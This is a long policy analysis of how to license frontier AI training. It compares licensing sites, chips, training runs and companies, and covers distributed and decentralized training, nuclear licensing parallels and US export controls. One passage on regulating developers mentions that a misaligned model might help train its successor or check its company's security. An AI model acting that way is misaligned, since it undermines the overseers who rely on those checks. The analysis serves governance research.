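Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, today's largest is closer to 10,000 times the size of the Covenant-72B run.

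Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest of its kind. Epoch AI had estimated that earlier internet runs reached 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than theirs, so the claim may depend on how one counts. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster.

Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B is well behind this trend. Growth of 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1, which finished in late 2024, would have produced a run about six times as large as Covenant-72B by March 2026.

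Epoch AI thinks internet connections are unlikely to limit decentralized training runs, but volunteers may not be able to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer effort so far was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half of what it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. Bitcoin is a more worrying precedent for a regulator, because it pays people to take part. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized runs to reach the frontier this decade.

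Training runs spread over many sites could still produce models that match the frontier of a few years earlier, helped by efficiency gains that reduce the computing power any developer needs to reach a given capability. Reinforcement learning would also help, since contributors can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2, collecting attempts from more than 800 nodes (separate computers or groups of computers).

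### What is left of a site license

Distributed training at the frontier would hardly affect licensing based on a site's capacity, because each campus is large enough to need a license whatever its chips are doing. At 40% of peak speed, Fairwater Atlanta's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four days without using any chips in Wisconsin.

Conditions on the training run are much easier to evade. Suppose each license requires the operator to report any run that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the site. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP split equally among 12 sites would use about 8 × 10²⁵ at each, so none of the operators would have to report it. Kryś and colleagues call deliberate splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. They think it would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information about their customers.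 *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training seriously challenges rules that depend on finding large clusters, so regulators need to design those rules with it in mind.

Suspending a license would also be less effective. If the run already occupies two campuses and one is closed, the other has an up-to-date copy of the weights, so the developer has nothing to move. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the software would treat a closed site much like a broken one. If one of eight equal sites closed with 45 days of training left, the other seven would need about 51 days to finish. Stopping the run would require closing all eight sites at once, which a state government couldn't order if some of them were in other states.

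A regulator that strictly capped the data leaving each site would in effect require each run to stay on one site. If a site followed the draft SL5 standard and capped outgoing data at one megabit per second, the two-terabyte exchange would take 185 days. With compression as strong as Covenant-72B's, each exchange would still take two and a half days, which is far too slow for a three-month run.

That might suit the regulator, but it would forbid an arrangement that companies may need to find enough electricity. The regulator could instead allow a fast encrypted link between two licensed sites, protect both ends to the same standard, and apply the stricter cap to traffic leaving the pair. The second site would add another set of staff who could steal the weights.

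### Adding sites together

The simplest legal answer is to count all of an owner's sites as one. The Senate's moratorium bill comes close to this by referring to "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common ownership or control. Microsoft owns both Fairwater campuses, in Wisconsin and Georgia, and links them with its own fiber. Under the bill's wording, they are a single AI data center if "connected" covers cables, but two if it means physical closeness.

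Both campuses exceed the bill's power threshold on either reading, but the broad reading causes problems for the other sites on the network. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, the same fiber backbone connects Microsoft's earlier AI supercomputers. On the broad reading, they would all belong to a single data center, and so would a 2 MW room that Microsoft connected to the network next year. New racks in that room could then count as an upgrade to an AI data center of more than a gigawatt.

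A court might well refuse to read the bill that broadly. The Environmental Protection Agency once treated a gas plant and about 100 wells, joined by pipelines and spread over some 43 square miles, as "adjacent" because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected that reading and held that the word refers to physical distance. The bill's sponsors could fairly reply that "otherwise connected" must add something to "adjacent", but defining the phrase would be safer.

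Defining a cluster by the speed of its links no longer works well. President Biden's order applied its 100-gigabit-per-second test only within a single data center, so it would have counted the Fairwater campuses separately. Removing the single-data-center condition would cover sites linked by Microsoft's backbone, but not Google's four regions, which worked together at two to five gigabits per second. A limit low enough to include those regions would also include ordinary office connections.

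A rule that adds up each owner's buildings could also miss a training run spread over several sites. OpenAI uses Oracle's campus in Abilene and Microsoft's in Atlanta, and the rule would count the two campuses separately even if OpenAI trained one model at both. To cover that case, the rule would have to add up the chips that one developer can use, whoever owns them, and cloud companies would have to report their large customers to the agency.

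Adding together all of a company's sites could require licenses for a lot of harmless computing. With a 100 MW threshold, a developer with twelve 90 MW sites would need no licenses if the agency counted each site separately, and twelve if it added them together. But a cloud company with 150 rooms of 1 MW each, serving customers in different cities, would then need 150 licenses. The agency could exempt the cloud company by ignoring sites below, say, 10 MW. The developer would still need licenses unless it split its gigawatt among more than 100 sites. Each site would need its own power supply and staff, and if the sites used DiLoCo over slow connections, Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that the run would need about two and a half times as much computation. Few legitimate companies would think that worthwhile, and tracking individual chips would help the agency find those that did.

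### Approving the run wherever it happens

Another answer is to license the training run itself. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already applies to the model, however many sites the developer used, so all 10²⁷ FLOP of the 12-site run would count toward it. An approval for the run could also name every site and give one official the power to stop the run at all of them.

The weakness is that the developer supplies the total. As Ansari points out, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check it, or to find out whether a developer has split a run to stay below a limit. Site licenses could supply part of the missing evidence. Each operator would log how many chips each run used and for how long, and the agency would add up the figures across sites.

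Recomputing part of a run, as in Shavit's scheme, becomes more complicated when updates keep arriving from other sites. An inspector at one campus would need a record of every update from the others and the order in which they arrived. This seems feasible, because Google's engineers log the messages in Decoupled DiLoCo so that they can replay a run exactly when looking for faults. An inspector could use the same log.

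None of this works as well for decentralized training. Covenant-72B's contributors had no common owner, so a rule that adds up an owner's sites would still count each contributor separately. Eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, which is slightly above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and far below every other proposed facility threshold.

The run did depend on a few identifiable organizations. Covenant AI designed it and released the model, so it could have applied for a license. Participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company that has to obey court orders. An order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare could probably have interrupted the run, at least until the participants made other arrangements. Some developers want to remove such central points. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system had yet done so, but if one does,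 there may be nobody for a regulator to license.

Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should try to prevent decentralized training. It could let hospitals or car makers contribute to a model without handing over their data, and it could keep a few companies from controlling all the capable models. They think it may not need any intervention if it lags far enough behind the frontier and people use that time to build defenses.

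## Would it be better to license the chip, the training run or the company?

Besides reactor sites, the NRC licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, companies that build reactors in factories, and anyone who holds significant amounts of nuclear material. A hospital with a strong radioactive source needs a materials license even though it has no reactor. In June the agency proposed new rules for materials licensing. *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* (Patel, 2026) describes them as covering several steps outside the reactor license.

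An AI regulator could similarly choose to license chips, training runs or whole companies, either instead of data centers or as well as them.

### Reactors that arrive with their fuel

Reactor licensing is becoming less tied to the site. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. The framework is optional and took effect on April 29, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It allows a manufacturer to load the fuel at its factory and ship the fueled reactor to the plant that will run it. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) calls this a "seismic shift" because loading fuel on site used to mark the change from construction to operation.

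Part 53 also relaxes the old preference for sparsely populated sites. A company can propose a site in a town of more than about 25,000 people if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society supports it.

A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for very small reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes construction permits that could cover many sites or a large geographical area, remotely operated reactors, and targeted inspections in place of full-time resident inspectors. One licensed operator might oversee a fleet, according to POWER Magazine. The NRC expects to issue permits and licenses in 6 to 12 months. After a transportable reactor finished its work, its owner could move it to a central facility for refurbishment or decommissioning.

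Part 57 apparently wasn't final by October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300. That rule lets companies support a commercial application with evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorized. *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (Perkins Coie, 2026) summed up the proposed version as "build once, certify once, scale everywhere". The safety evidence would then be tied to the design, and the applicant would have to explain any changes, including a different site.

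The NRC can relax site licensing for small reactors because engineers can work out the worst accident one could have and show that the consequences would be minor. Nobody can do that calculation for a frontier model, so the NRC's change doesn't show that AI regulators should avoid starting with the site. The NRC would also keep its other licenses. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a factory could load fuel only under the rules for nuclear materials, and the reactor would need features that prevent a chain reaction during storage and transport. As reactors become easier to move, the licenses for the material, the design and the manufacturer matter more. This is a reasonable argument for licensing something besides the building in AI, where the hazard is a file and so is easy to move.

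### Treating chips like nuclear material

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments account for AI chips as they do for nuclear material, mainly to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, but thinks chips are easier to control because manufacturers can build locks into them.

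The simplest version is a registry. Each advanced chip would get a unique identifier, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Ansari thinks this is achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. The registry would work like the accounts nuclear inspectors keep for uranium, but chips are easier to count.

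A registry depends on honest reports, so several proposals would have chips confirm where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Using several servers can narrow the location further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Ansari also notes that the H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the responses.

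The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because anyone can delay a reply. It could show that a chip sold to a company in Texas isn't in China. It probably couldn't show which of two neighboring buildings the chip is in, which an inspector enforcing a facility license might well need to know.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location. The bill would not require American companies to get a license to use chips at home, though regulators could use the same technology for domestic licensing.

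More ambitious designs would control what chips can do. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, and chips that perform a set number of operations and then need new permission. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of tiny circuits would each control an essential part of the chip and stop it from working when the permission ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for defenses against tampering.

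A gentler design would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expired. Work that would have taken the cluster 90 days would then take almost 25 years.

Aguirre and Ansari disagree about how soon any of this could happen. Aguirre thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Ansari thinks off-switches need more research, and notes that the H100's security features weren't designed to protect the chip from someone with physical access. Ansari's assessment is more detailed and probably more accurate. But a domestic regulator wouldn't need perfect locks because, as Ansari also argues, tampering only has to cost a commercial company more than obeying the law. Chips already in use would still have no locks.

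Limits on connections may also be too loose to prevent training across several sites. Ansari mentions a proposal to restrict each chip to less than one gigabyte per second outside an approved group. That limit equals eight gigabits per second, more than Google needed to train a model across four regions. A strict approved list would work better, but a developer might still pass updates between clusters through ordinary servers.

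### Licensing the training run

A license could instead cover what the developer does with the chips. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI activities, and that the models of 2023 didn't yet warrant it.

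Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to license a model's development rather than wait until its deployment to regulate it. Someone could steal or leak the model before its release. Companies also use models internally and let outside workers test them, so a model can have large effects before its official deployment. Some models may never be released, because the developer would rather sell the models' output.

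To get a development license, a company might have to show that it can protect the model's weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new run. Other laws already work this way. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. The germ program seems closer to AI training than reactor licensing does, because a small sample of a germ can be grown into more, much as weights can be copied.

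A run license has the advantage of covering the activity that creates a dangerous model, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. The main difficulty is deciding which runs need one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the choices a lawmaker would face. Should a run's total computation include what another model used to write the training data? If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after its release, does its training ever end?

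Whether a run needs a license can depend on which computation counts toward its total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the main run, 3 × 10²⁵ to generate training data, and 1 × 10²⁵ on training that it later discards. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would need a license if all three count, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if only the main run does. Different states could choose different definitions, and companies would have good reason to plan around them.

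Ball and Ramakrishnan also give a real example. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Training it almost certainly took fewer operations than the bill's threshold.

A regulator could instead base the license on what a model can do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring more regulation.

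Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about when to introduce licensing, because officials have little basis for granting or refusing a license without good tests and standards. They also worried that early rules could become rigid, that a regulator without enough experts would depend on the companies it oversees, and that the cost of compliance would protect large developers from competition. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

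### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating the developer as a whole. Their sample law covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can measure spending without deciding where one model ends and the next begins. The threshold would exempt small companies, and they estimate that only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier in 2025.

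Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they watch the whole bank because bad management can make its products risky overnight. Both authors argue that a released model needs continuous monitoring and that a fault in one AI system can spread to others. For example, a misaligned model might help train its successor or check the company's own security.

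Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews risks. It could also combine two models that are fairly safe separately, such as a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. A license for one training run or one building could easily miss these risks.

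Three states have passed laws that put duties on developers:

| Law | In force | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

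None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. California places its most extensive duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure. California's law therefore combines the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting computation.

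Revenue and spending tests also cover different companies. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and spent it all on training, without selling anything, would avoid California's fullest duties but fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

Fines on developers are small compared with the cost of suspending a facility's license. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while closing a 1 GW campus for 60 days would waste nearly $1 billion.

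Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger federal rules in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The evaluators would be a little like the NRC's resident inspectors, but they would watch the people who make decisions about models as well as the machines. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the government could block risky training, the plan would in effect come close to a license.

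A developer could try to evade a company rule by setting up several companies, each spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labor law. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice. Their argument seems right for the large developers, whose spending is hard to disguise.

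Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities become cheap, the rule will miss many of the companies that have them. They admit they don't have a very good answer, but they suggest investing heavily in defenses. They expect the largest developers would need special oversight even then.

### Three changes, four kinds of license

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. At 40% of top speed, the run needs 160,000 H100s and about 225 MW of IT power. Assume that the law has four parts:

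- Any data center above 100 MW needs a facility license.
- A registry lists the owner and location of every advanced AI chip.
- Any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs approval.
- Any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must follow safety rules.

All four parts cover the original plan.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same model tenfold, the run would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16,000 H100s and about 22 MW. It would no longer need approval, and neither would a data center just large enough to hold it. The registry would still list the 16,000 chips, but officials would have less reason to notice them among the millions of others. A limit on the size of clusters would fail unless officials lowered it. Aguirre accepts that this could happen to the caps proposed in *Keep the Future Human*, which start at 10²⁷ FLOP, and cites a study in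 which the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take two and a half years.

The company rule does better with large developers, because they would probably spend the savings on a bigger model, but worse with newcomers. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the cheaper run would cost about $69 million. If that were a tenth of a newcomer's spending on computing for research, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024, that spending would be about $700 million. Adding salaries might or might not take the total above $1 billion.

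Splitting the original run between two campuses changes much less. Each campus would need about 112 MW, so both would still need facility licenses, but officials would have to close both to stop the run. The chip registry would record where the chips were, but not that they were working together. The approval for the run would still apply if the developer reported the total for both campuses, and the split wouldn't affect the company rule.

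If a developer rented its chips, the cloud company would hold the facility license and appear in the registry, so officials could not learn from either who was training the model. The cloud company would have to pass on any condition, such as "test the model for dangerous abilities," through the rental contract. The run approval and the company rule would apply to the developer directly, since rent counts as spending.

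Cloud companies could also help enforce the approval by asking to see it before supplying enough chips for a large run. Ansari describes a proposal in which they would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as it approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

A foreign developer that rented chips in Virginia would be an exception. An American regulator might have trouble inspecting the developer's offices or collecting a fine, but it could order the licensed data center to cut off the developer's access to the chips.

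| What the law covers | Computation falls tenfold | Two campuses | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Fails for a new, smaller site | Works, but officials must act at both | Partly: binds the owner, not the developer |
| Chip | Partly: the registry works, but fixed limits fail | Works for counting chips, not for linking them to a run | Partly: shows the owner, not the user |
| Training run | Fails unless the threshold falls | Works if the developer reports the total | Works, with checks by cloud companies |
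| Company | Works for large developers, may miss newcomers | Works | Works, except for some foreign developers |

The company is the best of the four for deciding who must obey the rules. But regulating companies doesn't by itself give officials a way to check what a developer reports or to shut off its computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that company regulation at its strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with site-specific licenses and continuous inspections. A law could require any developer above $1 billion to do its large training runs at licensed sites, whether it owned or rented them. The facility license would then help enforce duties the company already had, and its threshold wouldn't have to cover every dangerous project.

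Chip registries could reveal large collections of chips that belong to no licensed site or known developer, which the other three kinds of rule would usually miss. Hardware off-switches are harder to justify for domestic licensing, since a court order can already stop most companies.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to borrowing from nuclear policy at all. AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use has been the bomb. AI also has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and better software reduces the need for such chips. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position completely, while a slightly better AI model usually brings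 only a slight advantage.

Most of this is an argument against an international system that stops countries from getting AI, so it applies most directly to treating chips like uranium. It is a weaker argument against a license modeled on reactor licenses. An American utility can buy all the reactor fuel it needs, but it can't run a reactor without a license. That license works because the government has authority over the utility, whether or not uranium is scarce.

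Gradual differences in capability aren't a serious obstacle either. Laws often draw a line through something that varies gradually, such as a bank's size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of a proxy if it is a good one.

*AI Frontiers* favors learning from organizations such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. But the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a new drug is a kind of license. Anderljung and colleagues list drugs, aircraft, banking and power generation as industries where companies need permission first. Someone could therefore reject the comparison with nuclear weapons and still support licensing AI.

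The point about AI's many uses is harder to answer. Electricity has many uses too, but the NRC doesn't need to know what people do with it because the danger is at the plant. Much of the danger from AI lies in how people use it. *AI Frontiers* adds that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments can't control AI by controlling a small set of companies or machines. In that case, licensing the chip, the run or the company would have much the same problem as licensing the site, and governments would have to rely more on rules for particular uses and on defenses against misuse.

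## What would facility licensing cost, and could builders go abroad?

Facility licensing would delay builders, add to their expenses, and give officials a good deal of power over them. A careful law could avoid some of these problems, but others come with any power to refuse permission. If the burden were heavy enough, companies might build abroad, where they wouldn't need an American facility license.

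### Waiting for permission

Delay is expensive mainly because AI chips are expensive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that building a data center costs about $45,000 for each H100 in it. That is $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity costs about 5% as much. Leaving a chip idle for 18 days therefore wastes about as much money as its electricity costs in a year.

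The cost also depends on when the delay comes. A 180-day wait at a finished 1 GW campus would cost almost $2.9 billion, at about $16 million a day in lost value. If the developer had finished the buildings but not yet bought the chips, the same wait would cost about $300 million. A wait before construction would cost even less, but the developer would fall behind. At the current pace of growth, a campus planned to match the record for computing power would have only half the new record if it opened seven months late.

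An agency could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the site during construction. A 24-month review of a campus that takes 18 months to build would add 24 months if construction had to wait, but only six if the two started together. The agency might, however, refuse the license after the builder had spent $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. An early decision on the site, like the NRC's early site permits, would remove part of that risk.

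Unpredictable reviews also raise financing costs. IFP points out that investors often demand a higher return when they can't tell how long permits will take. One extra percentage point on a $38 billion campus is $380 million a year. A legal deadline for the agency's decision would help if the agency had enough experts to meet it.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more concerned about people outside the industry. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that restraining AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and that no government could keep up such restrictions for long. A license for new campuses wouldn't switch off the models that doctors and farmers already use, so people should lose little if reviews are quick. They would lose more if slow reviews left too few chips to serve everyone.

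### Ordinary data centers

Koonin also argues that a data center for advertising, weather modeling or financial analysis differs from one that trains language models "only in degree". If licensing were based on megawatts alone, a 120 MW site that handled email and payroll would need the same license as an AI cluster of that size.

The law could exempt general cloud computing by requiring a license only if a site also has a minimum number of AI chips, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents. An ordinary data center would then only have to declare that it had fewer. Its owner could fill it with AI chips later, so the exemption would have to end if that happened. Cloud companies that rent AI chips to thousands of small customers are a harder case, because the same chips could train a large model. A lighter license might suit them, one that sets security rules and requires customer records but not approval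 of each job.

Koonin goes further and claims that AI development has no unique observable footprint, and that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account. This is nearly true of small models. At $2 per H100 per hour, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's would cost about $670,000. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, and analysts can find the largest campuses in satellite images. His argument is therefore stronger against a low licensing threshold than against a license for the largest sites.

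### Who could afford a license?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, object to licensing AI developers in general and to enforcing licenses by monitoring data centers. They expect malicious developers to ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor more and more computers to catch them as training gets cheaper. Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023, which took 384 older Nvidia chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost at under $1 million, though the hourly prices they quote give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They conclude that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

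Kapoor and Narayanan also think licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving only a few companies to build the leading models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security flaws. If every employer used the same model to screen applicants, someone it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. Those few companies would greatly influence what chatbots say and what their users come to believe, and could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

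These two objections partly conflict, because a law that can't stop anyone from training a model would do little to protect large companies from competition. Both could be true if honest newcomers obeyed the law and malicious ones didn't. That is plausible for a model like Falcon, but an unlicensed 1 GW campus in Ohio is hard to imagine.

Licensing facilities would also exclude fewer people than licensing developers. A university or start-up could still rent chips at any licensed site. A 100 MW AI data center already costs about $3.8 billion to build, so the license would rarely be what stops someone from building one.

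Compliance would still be easier for large companies. If guards, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year at a site of any size, that would equal 0.3% of the annual loss in value of a 1 GW campus, 3% at a 100 MW site and 17% at a 20 MW site. These figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to set the threshold high or ask less of smaller sites.

### The power to refuse

An official who can stop a $38 billion project could use that power to pressure its owner for reasons unrelated to safety. Export licensing has already raised this concern. In July 2026 the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated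 with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. This doesn't prove that MGX bought the promise, but it gives competitors reason to wonder whether it did.

A facility license could leave officials less discretion. The law could require the agency to approve any site that passed published tests, to give written reasons for a refusal, and to let the company appeal to someone independent. But nobody has agreed on tests for a safe AI data center, except for physical and computer security.

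Courts would provide another check. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines licenses for models, finds that the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in a model, because due process protects that interest. This should be simpler for a building, which is plainly property. The agency would also need authority from Congress. Koonin reports that a June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models expressly bars its use to justify mandatory licensing.

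Inspection also puts trade secrets at risk. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who the inspectors would be and how they would protect what they learned. They would limit monitoring equipment to collecting what is needed to check a developer's stated purpose, excluding the training data. They also cite the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so the question of whether Apple had to help stayed open. A facility license could avoid a similar dispute by listing the inspectors' rights in advance.

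### Building in another country

Koonin thinks AI companies could avoid supervision in ways that banks can't. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it has to accept supervision. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work over several countries, or publish its models.

A new data center needs power, land and chips, and the Gulf states can provide power and land quickly. According to IFP, they have cheap fossil fuels and trillion-dollar state investment funds that can pay construction costs up front. Cheap electricity is probably a minor attraction, since even free power would save an amount equal to only about 5% of the annual hardware cost. Getting power a year sooner would be worth much more.

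IFP also lists reasons for builders to stay in the United States, which has the best engineers for gigawatt-scale sites and intelligence agencies that are better able to protect a data center from theft. Washington also has some control over sites abroad because it can set conditions on chip exports. A developer that moved its data centers would usually still have American staff, investors and customers, so a rule that applied to the company could still apply after the move.

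An international agreement like MIRI's draft treaty would leave builders with fewer places to go, but it could take a long time. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The IAEA's statute took three more years to negotiate and another year to enter into force.

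### Approving data centers abroad

The closest thing to a facility license that the United States has adopted applies only to data centers in other countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Validated End User program to them. Companies normally needed an export license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, but the program let a data center that had passed a review receive chips without a separate license each time.

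The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), requires much of the information a domestic licensing agency would want. Applicants must list their current and potential customers, disclose dealings with blacklisted organizations, and describe the security at each location. They must also submit plans for vetting staff, logging activity and reporting incidents, and explain how much computing each use requires. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the application and consider whether the host government has promised that the technology will be used safely.

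An approval covers specific data centers, and the operator can't move the chips to another site in the same country unless that site is also approved. Conditions can include security measures, limits on who may enter, and a ban on supplying large amounts of computing power to customers of concern. Every six months the operator reports its stock of chips, what they are used for and which customers use them. American officials can inspect the sites, and BIS can change, suspend or revoke the approval.

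This resembles a reactor license in naming the site, setting conditions and allowing inspection. But BIS had the narrower purpose of keeping computing power away from foreign adversaries, and the rule does not require approval for a large training run by an acceptable customer. Revoking an approval cuts off new chips but leaves installed ones running, so it does less than closing a reactor. An operator that fails the review can still apply for ordinary export licenses.

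The program also depends on a license requirement that participants can avoid by joining. If chips no longer need a license for a given location, the conditions attached to them lapse. BIS had expected only about ten applications.

### From a worldwide rule to a deal with the UAE

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. IFP says it capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive. The rule also revised the program for approved data centers and, according to BIS, added controls on exporting the weights of some advanced private models.

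Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. It said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued guidance the same day on chips used to train AI models and on preventing their diversion. BIS promised a replacement rule, but the old one stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

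In July 2026, BIS gave the UAE much easier terms by moving it into a favored group of countries that includes Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The Emirati government and approved companies can now import AI chips without a license. The approved companies include the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, as well as American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

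The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. These reasons have little to do with the security of any particular campus. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. Officials keep some influence because they still decide which companies to approve, but they have given up the chance to set new conditions each time an approved company needs a license for more chips.

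### The rules in late 2026

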